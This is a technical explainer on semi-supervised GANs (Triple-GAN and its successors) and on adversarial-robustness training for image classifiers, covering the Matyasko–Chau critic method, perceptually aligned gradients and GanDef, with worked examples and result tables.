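We can draw an image $x$ and its label $y$ from their joint distribution $p(x,y)$ by picking an image and then its label, or by picking a label and then an image of that class. In symbols, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y)$. A classifier approximates $p(y|x)$, and a generator that takes a class as input approximates $p(x|y)$.

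The classifier $C$ pairs a real image with a predicted label, which gives the distribution $p_c(x,y) = p(x)\,p_c(y|x)$. The generator $G$ draws a label $y$ and random noise $z$ and pairs the label with a generated image $G(y,z)$, which gives $p_g(x,y) = p(y)\,p_g(x|y)$. The discriminator $D$ receives a pair and outputs the probability that it came from the labelled data. A flawless picture of a horse with the label "ship" should get a low score. Scoring the image and label together lets the generator learn about classes, which it could not do from a discriminator that received only images.

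The three networks play the game

$$\min_{C,G}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log D(x,y)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_c}[\log(1-D(x,y))] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\log(1-D(x,y))]$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the classifier's pairs and the generator's. Li and colleagues used ½ throughout.

The discriminator never learns which network made a false pair, so what it faces is the mixture

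$$p_\alpha(x,y) = \alpha\,p_c(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,p_g(x,y)$$

The analysis of an ordinary GAN then carries over, with pairs in place of images and $p_\alpha$ in place of the generator's distribution. The best discriminator is

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x,y)+p_\alpha(x,y)}$$

and the game reaches its minimum exactly when $p = p_\alpha$.

Under this condition, if either the classifier or the generator matches the data, the other must match it too. But the mixture can also match the data when neither of them does. Suppose there are two images, A and B, and two labels, and that $\alpha$ is ½.

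| Pair | Data $p$ | Classifier $p_c$ | Generator $p_g$ | Mixture $p_\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, label 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| A, label 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B, label 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B, label 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Image A truly has label 1 in 80% of cases. The classifier gives that label a probability of 90%, while 70% of the generator's pairs containing image A have label 1. These errors cancel, so the best discriminator outputs ½ for every pair and the game is at its minimum. Both images and both labels still appear half the time in every column, and Li and colleagues prove that these overall frequencies always match across the columns when $p = p_\alpha$. Such false solutions can therefore get the link between images and labels wrong, but not the overall distribution of images.

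To rule them out, Li and colleagues added the ordinary supervised loss on labelled data, $\mathcal{R}_L = \mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log p_c(y|x)]$. For the classifier in the table, this loss is $-0.8\log 0.9 - 0.2\log 0.1 = 0.545$. For a classifier that assigns the true probability of 80%, it is 0.500, the lowest possible value. The difference between the two losses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $p_c$, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal.

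The adversarial loss is flat at the false solution, so the supervised loss determines which way the classifier moves. Once the classifier reaches 80%, the mixture no longer matches the data. The best discriminator then outputs 0.52 for the pair (A, label 1) and 0.44 for (A, label 2), which pushes the generator towards the correct pairs. The paper's main theorem is that the only remaining equilibrium is $p = p_c = p_g$.

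Like the original GAN proof, the theorem assumes networks that can represent any function and treats $p$ as known. It averages the supervised loss over the true distribution of image-label pairs, but in practice the average is over perhaps a hundred labelled images. A large network can fit those perfectly and still misclassify other images. The theorem therefore shows that the objectives are compatible, but not that a few labels are enough to train an accurate classifier.

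### Using generated images as labelled data

The generator can supply as many labelled images as the classifier needs. Li and colleagues therefore added what they call the pseudo discriminative loss,

$$\mathcal{R}_P = \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[-\log p_c(y|x)]$$

which is the supervised loss on generated images, with the label given to the generator as the correct answer. For the classifier, minimising it is the same as minimising the KL divergence from $p_g$ to $p_c$. That divergence is zero when all three distributions coincide, so the equilibrium stays where it was. Only the classifier minimises this loss. A generator that minimised it too could do so by making only images that are easy to label.

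The loss helps only if the generator is good. In the example, 70% of the generator's copies of A carry label 1. If we ignore the adversarial term and give the generated images a weight of 0.1 relative to the labelled ones, the classifier settles at 79.1% for label 1, close to the true 80%. With a weight of 3, it settles at 72.5%. Li and colleagues used small weights, 0.1 or 0.03, and switched the loss on only after 200 or 300 passes through the data, when the generator could already make recognisable images.

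Each training round draws a batch of pairs from the labelled data, the classifier and the generator. The discriminator takes a gradient step to distinguish the labelled pairs from the rest. The classifier then takes a step on its adversarial loss, the supervised loss and the pseudo discriminative loss, and the generator takes a step on its own adversarial loss.

Labels are discrete, so the discriminator's gradient cannot pass through them to the classifier as it passes through pixels to the generator. The exact solution is to sum $\log(1-D(x,y))$ over all labels, weighting each term by the probability the classifier gives that label. Li and colleagues considered this too slow and kept only the term for the most probable label. They argued that the resulting bias is small because the classifier is usually confident.

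When the classifier is not confident, the shortcut can push it in the wrong direction. Suppose it gives label 1 a probability of 0.6, and the discriminator outputs 0.3 for label 1 and 0.6 for label 2. The full sum is $0.6\log 0.7 + 0.4\log 0.4$, and moving probability to label 2 correctly lowers it. The shortcut keeps only $0.6\log 0.7$. Since the logarithm is negative, the classifier lowers this term by becoming more certain of label 1. The discriminator's output affects only the size of this push, so in this form the adversarial loss works much like a reward for confidence.

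With so few labelled pairs, the discriminator may memorise them and reject everything else, and the generator may then collapse onto copies of the labelled images. To prevent this, Li and colleagues had the classifier label some of the unlabelled images and gave these pairs to the discriminator as real examples. This departs from the theory, because the discriminator now receives the classifier's pairs as both real and fake examples, and its target becomes a blend of $p$ and $p_c$.

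Li and colleagues also gave the classifier an extra loss on unlabelled images. On MNIST and SVHN, this loss rewards confident predictions that are balanced across the classes. On CIFAR-10, it penalises the classifier for changing its prediction when random noise, such as dropout, changes. They acknowledge that these steps may bias the solution, and justify them by the results.

### Results

The table gives error rates in per cent on test images, with the number of labels used in training.

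| Method | MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatGAN | 1.39 | – | 19.58 |
| Salimans and colleagues, feature matching | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.63 |
| Triple-GAN | 0.91 | 5.77 | 16.99 |
| Dai and colleagues | 0.80 | 4.25 | 14.41 |

Triple-GAN's MNIST result has a standard deviation of 0.58 over ten runs, so it is indistinguishable from feature matching's result. The differences on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are larger. With 20 labels on MNIST, Triple-GAN's error was 4.81%, compared with 16.77% for feature matching, but Triple-GAN's standard deviation was as large as its mean error.

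Dai and colleagues classified images more accurately than Triple-GAN on all three datasets, using a deliberately bad generator. A classifier therefore does not need a good generator to benefit from a GAN. Their method sacrifices image quality, whereas Triple-GAN produced recognisable pictures of a requested class. On CIFAR-10, Triple-GAN scored 5.08 on the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, compared with 3.87 for feature matching.

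Li and colleagues also tested Triple-GAN on SVHN with parts removed. The classifier alone, with its loss on unlabelled images, had an error above 10%. The three-player game without the pseudo discriminative loss reduced this to about 7.8%, and the complete method reduced it to 5.77%. They take the 7.8% as evidence for separating the classifier from the discriminator, because feature matching, which uses one network for both, gave 8.11%. But the 8.11% has a standard deviation of 1.3, so the difference may be noise. The clear gain over the two-player method comes from the pseudo discriminative loss, which trains the classifier on generated images. On CIFAR-10, where the generated images were worse, the complete method reduced the classifier's error only from 17.7% to 16.99%.

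### What the journal version changed

With three players, each network can have its own architecture and loss. This helps because the best semi-supervised classifiers and the best GAN discriminators differed greatly in both, and Li and colleagues took advantage of it in the journal version of Triple-GAN. That version uses a mean teacher classifier, which is trained to match the predictions of a copy whose weights are a running average of its own past weights. Its discriminator can score an image against every label in a single pass, which made it practical to compute the exact sum over labels instead of using only the most probable label. The pseudo discriminative loss, formerly an addition, became part of the stated objective, with a weight of 3.

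Compared with the mean teacher classifier alone, the error fell from 5.39% to 3.96% on SVHN and from 16.37% to 12.41% on CIFAR-10. With only 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, it fell from 28.34% to 18.19%. None of these results used data augmentation, the standard practice of training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image.

In new ablations on CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labels and augmentation, the mean teacher alone had an error of 13.18%. The three-player game had a slightly higher error, 13.68%, when the weight of the pseudo discriminative loss was zero. The error fell to 10.90% with a weight of 1 and 10.01% with a weight of 3, then rose to 11.97% with a weight of 10. In this setting, the game helped by training a generator whose images the classifier could learn from, while the adversarial loss did not directly improve the classifier.

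The benefit also shrinks as the classifier gets better at using unlabelled images by itself:

| Classifier's loss on unlabelled images | Error alone (%) | Error in Triple-GAN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.48 | 13.91 |
| Reward for confident predictions | 18.23 | 12.98 |
| Mean teacher | 13.18 | 10.01 |

With a stronger 26-layer network, the improvement at 4,000 labels almost vanished, with error falling only from 6.61% to 6.54%. Li and colleagues concluded that their generator could not usefully improve a classifier that good, and suggested using a better GAN.

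When trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, with no unlabelled images and no augmentation, Triple-GAN reduced the mean teacher's error only from 21.02% to 20.07%, because so few images are not enough to train a good generator. Most of the generator's contribution therefore seems to come from the unlabelled data. The journal version also acknowledges that the implementation "does not rigorously follow the theoretical analysis".

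### Semi-supervised GANs today

Triple-GAN is still a strong baseline when labels are very scarce. Manni, Lauretti and colleagues (2025), in *SPARSE Data, Rich Results*, compared GAN-based methods on eleven medical image datasets. Their method also has three networks, but its generator alters real images instead of starting from noise. With five labeled images per class, Triple-GAN averaged 64.23% accuracy. The new method's classifier reached 63.21% alone and 66.22% when its predictions were averaged with the discriminator's, but that lead over Triple-GAN was not statistically significant.

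A two-player method in the same comparison reached only 25.80% accuracy, but this is weak evidence for adding a third player because the method seems to have failed to train. Its accuracy rose only to 27.28% with ten times as many labels, and Manni and colleagues did not tune any of the methods.

*Population-Based Multi-Objective Training of Discriminators for Semi-Supervised GANs* (Sedeño, Chicano and Toutouh, 2026) still uses the two-player design, with both jobs in one network, but doesn't add the two losses together. It trains a population of discriminators and keeps those that no other member beats on both losses at once. On MNIST with 1,000 labels, the best variant reached a median accuracy of 90%, compared with 75% for a standard two-player GAN. Triple-GAN had reached about 99% with 100 labels nine years earlier, so the result mainly shows an improvement over this particular baseline,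 not an advance in the field.

The training curves from Sedeño and colleagues are relevant to the conflict of roles. In populations of several networks, accuracy peaked after 10 to 20 passes through the data and then declined, which they attribute to the generated images becoming more realistic. With a single generator and discriminator, accuracy rose more slowly and then levelled off, so competition within the population may be part of the cause.

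For larger problems, the field has mostly moved away from GANs. *Diffusion Models and Semi-Supervised Learners Benefit Mutually with Few Labels* (You, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) observes that methods without a generator had come to dominate semi-supervised classification. Chongxuan Li and Jun Zhu, who worked on Triple-GAN, also worked on this paper. Its method keeps the exchange between classifier and generator but drops the adversarial game. A classifier trained on the few labels assigns a label to every image. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, learns from those labels. The classifier then trains again on both real and generated images.

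This method has no discriminator, and each stage finishes before the next begins. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached 59.0% accuracy with one labelled image per class and 74.4% with five. Without generated images, the same classifiers scored 2.8 and 2.0 points lower. The method keeps only the part of Triple-GAN that its ablations had singled out, which is training the classifier on labelled images from a generator.

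## How does a critic make a classifier robust?

Triple-GAN's discriminator checks whether an image and a label belong together. Matyasko and Chau apply the same kind of check to a classifier's mistakes. They attack an image until the classifier gives it a chosen wrong label, and a critic then checks whether the result looks like an image from that class.

Adversarial training assumes that no change within the perturbation budget alters what the picture shows. This assumption fails when the budget is large enough. A single budget also suits some images better than others, because some lie much closer to a decision boundary. There is evidence that attacks sometimes change the right answer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a test in which people and GPT-4 examined 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a leading classifier.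 The paper classes 727 of them as invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or added a recognisable one from another class.

Matyasko and Chau therefore set no limit on the size of an attack during training. By their criterion, a classifier is robust if an image attacked towards class $k$ looks like real data of class $k$. Turning a 1 into a 7 by adding a stroke across the top is acceptable, since a person would change their answer too. Training should instead prevent the classifier from confidently calling an image a 7 when it still looks like a 1. One of the reviews that the NIPS (2018) conference published with the paper describes this as separating harmful errors from unavoidable ones, since some digits lie between two classes.

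### Why the critic needs the label

The criterion compares two distributions of image-label pairs. The real pairs follow the joint distribution $p(x,y)$. To make an attacked pair, take a natural image of some other class, attack it towards class $k$, and pair the result with the label $k$. If $p_{\text{adv}}(x,y)$ is the distribution of these pairs, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[L(\theta,x,y)] + \lambda\, \mathcal{D}\big[p(x,y),\, p_{\text{adv}}(x,y)\big]$$

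where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance between distributions and $\lambda$ sets how much robustness counts against accuracy.

Comparing images alone would reward the wrong classifiers. If a tiny perturbation is enough to fool a classifier, its attacked images are almost identical to natural ones, so the distance between the two sets of images is close to zero. Suppose the data consist of 1s and 7s in equal numbers:

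| Pair | Real data | Attacked pairs, fragile classifier | Attacked pairs, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like 1, label 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Looks like 1, label 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Looks like 7, label 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Looks like 7, label 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three columns are half 1s and half 7s if we ignore the labels. When we include them, the fragile classifier's attacked pairs don't overlap with the real ones at all, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum of $\log 2$. The robust classifier's attacked pairs match the data exactly, because the attack had to turn each 1 into a 7 and each 7 into a 1.

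### The critic's loss and the classifier's loss

Estimating either distribution directly would be hard, so Matyasko and Chau train a critic to tell them apart, as in a GAN. The critic is one network with an output for each class. Output $D_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a natural image of class $k$ and not an image attacked towards class $k$. With $A_f(x,k)$ for the result of attacking $x$ towards class $k$ on the classifier $f$, each output solves

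$$\max_{D_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|k)}[\log D_k(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\neq k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|y)}\big[\log\big(1-D_k(A_f(x,k))\big)\big]$$

and the classifier solves

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[L(\theta,x,y)] - \lambda \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{y\neq k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|y)}\big[\log D_k(A_f(x,k))\big]$$

Both formulas differ from the published ones, which contain sign errors. Equation 4 of the paper has the critic minimise its expression, which would train it to mistake natural images for attacked ones. Equation 5 has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward the classifier when its attacked images look fake. The versions above are almost certainly what Matyasko and Chau meant, because the paper's text describes the standard GAN arrangement. Both published signs would be correct if $D_k$ were the probability that an image was attacked, but the critic's loss would then have no lower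 bound, and its gradient would be largest on images that the critic already gets right.

The label only selects which of the critic's outputs is used, whereas Triple-GAN's discriminator receives the label at every layer. Matyasko and Chau say that their design made the critic more stable and the classifier more robust, but they give no figures for the comparison. They also add noise to the input of each of the critic's layers and penalise large gradients in the critic, a common way to stabilise a GAN.

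A further term keeps the attack reversible. If an attack turns a 3 into an 8, a second attack back towards 3 should recover the original image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|s)}\big[\,\|A_f(A_f(x,t),s)-x\|_2\,\big]$$

where $s$ is the original class and $t$ the target. The idea comes from networks that translate images from one style to another. Without such a term, the attack could turn every 3 into the same convincing 8 and still satisfy a critic that looks at one image at a time. Matyasko and Chau justify the term more simply, saying that it stabilises the attack during training and improves robustness. Again they report no results without it.

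### An attack with an adaptive step

The role of the generator falls to a fixed algorithm with no weights of its own. It looks for the smallest perturbation $r$, in the $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary straight-line distance), that gives the target class a probability of at least $C$. Near the current image, the log probability of class $k$ changes by about $r\cdot\nabla_x\log p_k(x)$. The shortest step that makes up the shortfall therefore follows the gradient, and its length is

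$$\frac{\log C-\log p_k(x)}{\|\nabla_x\log p_k(x)\|_2}$$

The attack repeats this step until the probability reaches $C$ or it hits the step limit. It uses the logarithm of $p_k$ because the gradient of $p_k$ is close to zero when $p_k$ is small.

The four-input classifier from earlier shows how the step length adapts. It has weights $w=(2,-1,3,-2)$ and gives the input $(0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7)$ a probability of 0.71 for label $+1$ and 0.29 for label $-1$. Let the target be $-1$ with $C=0.71$, so that the attack aims to make $-1$ as probable as $+1$ was originally. The shortfall is $\log 0.71-\log 0.29=0.9$ and the gradient has length 3.02, so the first step has length 0.30 and raises the target's probability to 0.59. The next two steps have lengths 0.11 and 0.02 and raise it to 0.69 and then 0.71. By then the input is very close to $(0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9)$, which has a score of $-0.9$, compared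 with $+0.9$ for the original. An attack with a fixed step length would either overshoot or take many more iterations.

One NIPS reviewer objected that this search is just the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, with an adaptive step. That description is fair, and Matyasko and Chau make the same comparison. Their method differs more from PGD training in requiring that adversarial images be misclassified with high confidence. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves the image near the decision boundary, where it probably still has features of its original class. Another reviewer explained that forcing such images to look like typical data would do harm by pulling the boundary into the data and breaking it up.

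During training, $C$ is the classifier's running average confidence on natural images. The attack takes at most five steps and targets the class with the nearest decision boundary. Choosing targets at random gave a less robust classifier.

### Training through the attack

The critic's term in the classifier's loss depends on the classifier's weights only through the attacked image. If training treated that image as fixed, as PGD training does, the term would have no gradient with respect to those weights. Matyasko and Chau therefore backpropagate through every step of the attack, so the gradient accounts for how a change in the classifier's weights would change its adversarial examples.

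On the four-input classifier, the attack moves the input along $-w$. Suppose that real examples of the two classes differ only in the first and third inputs. The attack still changes the second input from 0.4 to 0.5 and the fourth from 0.7 to 0.9, because both have nonzero weights. A good critic will detect these changes, since real examples labelled $-1$ don't have them. Shrinking the classifier's second and fourth weights towards zero fixes this, because the attack then barely changes those inputs. An attacker has fewer inputs to exploit as a result, so making the attack look more natural can also make the classifier more robust.

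Each attack step contains the gradient $\nabla_x\log p_k$, so differentiating the attacked image with respect to the weights requires the mixed second derivatives $\partial^2\log p_k/\partial x\,\partial\theta$. Software can compute the required product without forming the full matrix, but the extra passes through the network still take time. Matyasko and Chau acknowledge the extra computation but give no timings. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports timings for a simpler method that differentiates through a single input gradient. It took 1.85 seconds per batch, compared with 0.75 for ordinary training and 2.94 for adversarial training with three PGD steps. The critic method differentiates through up to five steps, and its cycle term runs the attack a second time, so it is probably slower than PGD training with the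 same number of steps.

ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, may be a further obstacle in larger networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that their method failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU, where robust accuracy was 6.82%. It rose to 30.00% when they replaced ReLU with a smooth alternative. Standard adversarial training hardly changed, scoring 31.60% with ReLU and 32.64% with the alternative. Matyasko and Chau used ReLU in both of their classifiers. It evidently worked on small networks for handwritten digits, but it could cause the same difficulty in larger ones.

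The attack's stopping rule is also a problem for backpropagation, because the decision to take a step is yes-or-no and has no useful gradient. The published method substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Matyasko and Chau concede that this biases the gradient but say it works well in practice.

### Results on handwritten digits

Matyasko and Chau tested two MNIST classifiers, a fully connected network with three hidden layers and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They compared the critic with three other defences: adversarial training with FGSM at a budget of 0.1; virtual adversarial training, which penalises changes in the predicted probabilities and needs no labels; and margin maximisation, their own earlier method, which trains the classifier to keep its decision boundary far from the data.

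The paper measures robustness by the size of the smallest perturbation an attack finds, divided by the size of the image, both in the $\ell_2$ norm. A higher ratio means the classifier is more robust. The next table averages the ratio over the test set and ten training runs. The DeepFool attack, which steps repeatedly towards the nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack only have to change the label. The last column is for the paper's own attack, which must also make the classifier as confident in the wrong label as it was on the original image.

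| Network | Training | Clean error (%) | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | High-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 1.46 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.173 |
| Fully connected | FGSM | 0.90 | 0.228 | 0.210 | 0.299 |
| Fully connected | Virtual adversarial | 0.84 | 0.244 | 0.215 | 0.355 |
| Fully connected | Margin maximisation | 0.84 | 0.262 | 0.230 | 0.453 |
| Fully connected | Critic | 1.18 | 0.290 | 0.272 | 0.575 |
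| LeNet-5 | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.157 | 0.148 | 0.207 |
| LeNet-5 | FGSM | 0.55 | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.286 |
| LeNet-5 | Virtual adversarial | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.195 | 0.330 |
| LeNet-5 | Margin maximisation | 0.54 | 0.248 | 0.225 | 0.470 |
| LeNet-5 | Critic | 0.93 | 0.288 | 0.278 | 0.590 |

Every attack needed the largest perturbations to fool the classifier trained with the critic. Under Carlini–Wagner, they were 18% larger than with margin maximisation on the fully connected network and 24% larger on LeNet-5. However, the critic raised LeNet-5's error on clean images from 0.64% to 0.93%, while the other defences all reduced it.

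The criterion depends on what people see, so Matyasko and Chau also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label attacked images. They applied the high-confidence attack to the 10,000 test digits and divided the resulting images into 400 batches, each labelled by a different worker. The table gives the percentage of images that workers labelled as the attack's target and the percentage that they gave the original label.

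| Training | Fully connected: target | Fully connected: original | LeNet-5: target | LeNet-5: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 98.74 | 2.54 | 96.53 |
| FGSM | 19.02 | 77.21 | 19.10 | 75.94 |
| Virtual adversarial | 35.08 | 59.68 | 26.80 | 67.73 |
| Margin maximisation | 60.47 | 34.52 | 81.77 | 13.15 |
| Critic | 87.99 | 9.86 | 92.29 | 6.51 |

This is the best evidence for the method, because the attacked images did not look wrong to people. A critic is a neural network with its own weaknesses, so a classifier could in principle have fooled it with images that people would find wrong. The perturbations were also much larger than for the other classifiers, so some images could be expected to lose their original label. But only 1 to 2% of the images received a label that was neither the original nor the target, whereas large perturbations in meaningless directions would have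 produced digits that people couldn't read or read as something else.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the critic. Margin maximisation has no critic, yet people gave the target label to 81.77% of its attacked images on LeNet-5. The critic raised that share by about 10 points on LeNet-5 and by 28 on the fully connected network. A NIPS reviewer complained that the human test came with no statistics, and the published version still has no error bars, but the gap on the fully connected network is probably too wide to be due to chance.

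The robustness results have more serious limits. Matyasko and Chau used only MNIST and left harder datasets to future work. Their adversarial training baseline used one-step FGSM, although they cite Mądry and colleagues, who had already trained an MNIST classifier against PGD with perturbations up to three times as large. The baseline was also trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations but tested only on $\ell_2$ ones. Matyasko and Chau cut the Carlini–Wagner search from 10,000 iterations to 1,000, so the smallest perturbations that fool these classifiers may be smaller than those in the table.

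An average distance is also hard to compare with the robust accuracies that most papers report. Suppose that one classifier misclassifies its two test images after perturbations of 0.1 and 0.9, and another misclassifies both after perturbations of 0.4. The first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4, but under attack with a budget of 0.3 it gets only one image right, while the second gets both. We can't tell from the published results which kind of classifier the critic produces.

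### Meaningful gradients without a critic

The LeNet-5 result for margin maximisation suggests that robust training may make attacks look meaningful even when no term in the loss encourages it. Other researchers found the same on photographs. The gradient of an ordinary classifier's output with respect to the pixels looks like noise when plotted. For a robust classifier, the gradient often traces the object, and changing the image far enough along it adds recognisable features of the target class. Such gradients are usually called perceptually aligned gradients. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Tsipras and colleagues with first reporting them in 2019.

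Srinivas and colleagues explain this by noting that natural images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of possible pixel values. Noise can move an image along this surface or off it. Small random noise $u$ changes the classifier's output by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, and the average square of this change is proportional to $\|\nabla f\|^2$. For noise that only moves images off the surface, the average square is proportional to $\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$, where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. If such noise barely changes the output, the gradient must lie almost entirely along the surface, and so point towards other plausible images.

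They argue that robust training tends to produce such classifiers because all the training images lie on the surface, so a classifier needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart but none in other directions. They admit that this isn't a rigorous proof. To test it, they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to different levels of robustness and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model, which estimates the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. The similarity rose with robustness up to a point. Beyond that point, the classifiers also became insensitive to changes along the surface, and both similarity and accuracy fell.

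That decline supports Matyasko and Chau's criterion. Maximising the distance to the decision boundary can go too far and leave the classifier insensitive to changes that alter what the image shows. Training with a critic does not push an attack any further once the attacked images look real.

### Do meaningful gradients make a classifier robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They trained classifiers to have meaningful gradients without using any attacked images, and then measured robustness. Their loss is

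$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\sum_{k}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\, g(x,k)\big)\big]$$

where $f_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$ and $g(x,k)$ is a direction in which $x$ should come to look more like that class. The cosine compares only directions, so the loss doesn't explicitly ask for small gradients, which are a known source of robustness.

Nobody knows the correct directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest point from $x$ to some representative of class $k$, such as the average of its training images. A more principled choice uses Bayes' rule,

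$$\nabla_x\log p(k|x)=\nabla_x\log p(x|k)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

and takes both terms on the right from a diffusion model. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, in per cent, under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradients towards class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Gradients from diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
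| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Aligned gradients give some robustness, even when they point only toward a blurry class average. They don't replace adversarial training here, because each adversarially trained classifier was more accurate both on clean images and under the kind of attack it had trained on. The adversarially trained baselines were also not especially strong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* lists public CIFAR-10 models from 2020 and 2023 with robust accuracies of 43.21% and 71.07% at the same $\ell_\infty$ budget.

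The alignment method did beat adversarial training on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, with robust accuracy of 43.53% against 28.30% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Much of that gap reflects how badly adversarial training did with so few images, since its clean accuracy was just 54.90%, compared with 74.79% for the alignment method. Combining the two methods also helped on CIFAR-10, where adding the alignment loss to TRADES raised robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% and clean accuracy from 83.04% to 84.59%.

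Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked the same question on ImageNet with a much simpler target. Robust classifiers tend to have their largest gradients along the edges in an image, so the researchers trained a vision transformer to match its class gradients to those edges. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255 was 35.02%, compared with zero after ordinary training and 56.16% after adversarial training. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. It seems to be one cause, but their measurements suggest that it isn't enough. The edge-trained network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, even though its class gradients correlated more strongly with edges (0.61 versus 0.56).

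Today's robust classifiers still differ greatly from people in which images they assign to a class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes a harsher test than Matyasko and Chau's, because it starts from random noise instead of a natural image and follows the gradient until the classifier is more than 90% confident in a given class. The resulting images nearly always look like noise. For the most robust classifier shown, which has 71.07% robust accuracy, the method did produce a recognisable horse, dog and deer. But by one measure of dimension, the images that even the most robust models assign to a class vary in about 250 independent directions, while natural images vary in about ten.

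Researchers have nonetheless found uses for the gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses PGD to train a classifier whose gradients then steer an image generator towards a chosen class. Both papers get meaningful gradients from plain adversarial training, without a critic.

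### A discriminator that reads the classifier's outputs

*GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) also adds a discriminator to the training of a classifier, but its aim is nearly the opposite. Matyasko and Chau want a successful attack to change what the image shows, whereas Liu et al. keep the perturbation budget and want the attack to have no effect. Their discriminator receives the logits $z$, the scores that the classifier computes just before turning them into probabilities, instead of the image, and predicts whether the input was natural or attacked. The classifier learns to make that prediction impossible. The reasoning is that if an attack leaves no trace in the logits, the classifier must be relying on features that the attack can't change.

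With $s$ for the source of the input, natural or attacked, the game is

$$\min_C\max_D\;\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,x,y)]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[-\log D(s|z)]$$

where $x$ can be a natural image or a PGD example. The last expectation is the discriminator's error. With equal numbers of natural and attacked images, the best discriminator has an error of $\log 2=0.69$ if the logits contain no clue to the source. If the logits always let it be 90% sure, its error is 0.33. The classifier therefore gains by removing clues, and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. At $\gamma=0$, the method is ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of natural and attacked images.

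Liu and colleagues prove that if a classifier reaches the lowest conceivable value of this game, it labels images optimally and its logits are independent of the source. They don't prove that such a classifier exists, and they acknowledge that it may not exist in practice.

The discriminator also misses some errors, a problem similar to that of comparing images without labels. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label every 1 as a 7 and every 7 as a 1, with the usual confidence. The logits for attacked images then have the same distribution as those for natural images, so the discriminator can do no better than guess, even though the classifier gets every attacked image wrong. Only the classification loss on attacked images can correct this, so most of the robustness has to come from the underlying adversarial training.

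In the first version of GanDef, accuracy on clean MNIST digits fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch during training. Liu and colleagues traced this to the penalty on clues in the logits, which applied to natural images as well as attacked ones. They changed the classifier's loss to penalise only attacked images, which made training much steadier and improved accuracy. They say the proof still holds because the change affects only the classifier, but the classifier now minimises a different quantity from the one the proof analyses.

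On MNIST, GanDef and the adversarial training methods it was tested against scored within two percentage points of each other under PGD. The gaps were slightly larger on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Logit pairing, an alternative without a discriminator, directly penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
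|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.69 | 18.43 | 6.48 | 6.44 |
| PGD examples only | 82.06 | 56.18 | 51.51 | 48.33 |
| Natural and PGD examples | 83.70 | 52.21 | 47.11 | 43.48 |
| Logit pairing | 84.21 | 51.63 | 46.53 | 43.28 |
| GanDef | 84.05 | 54.14 | 49.21 | 45.62 |

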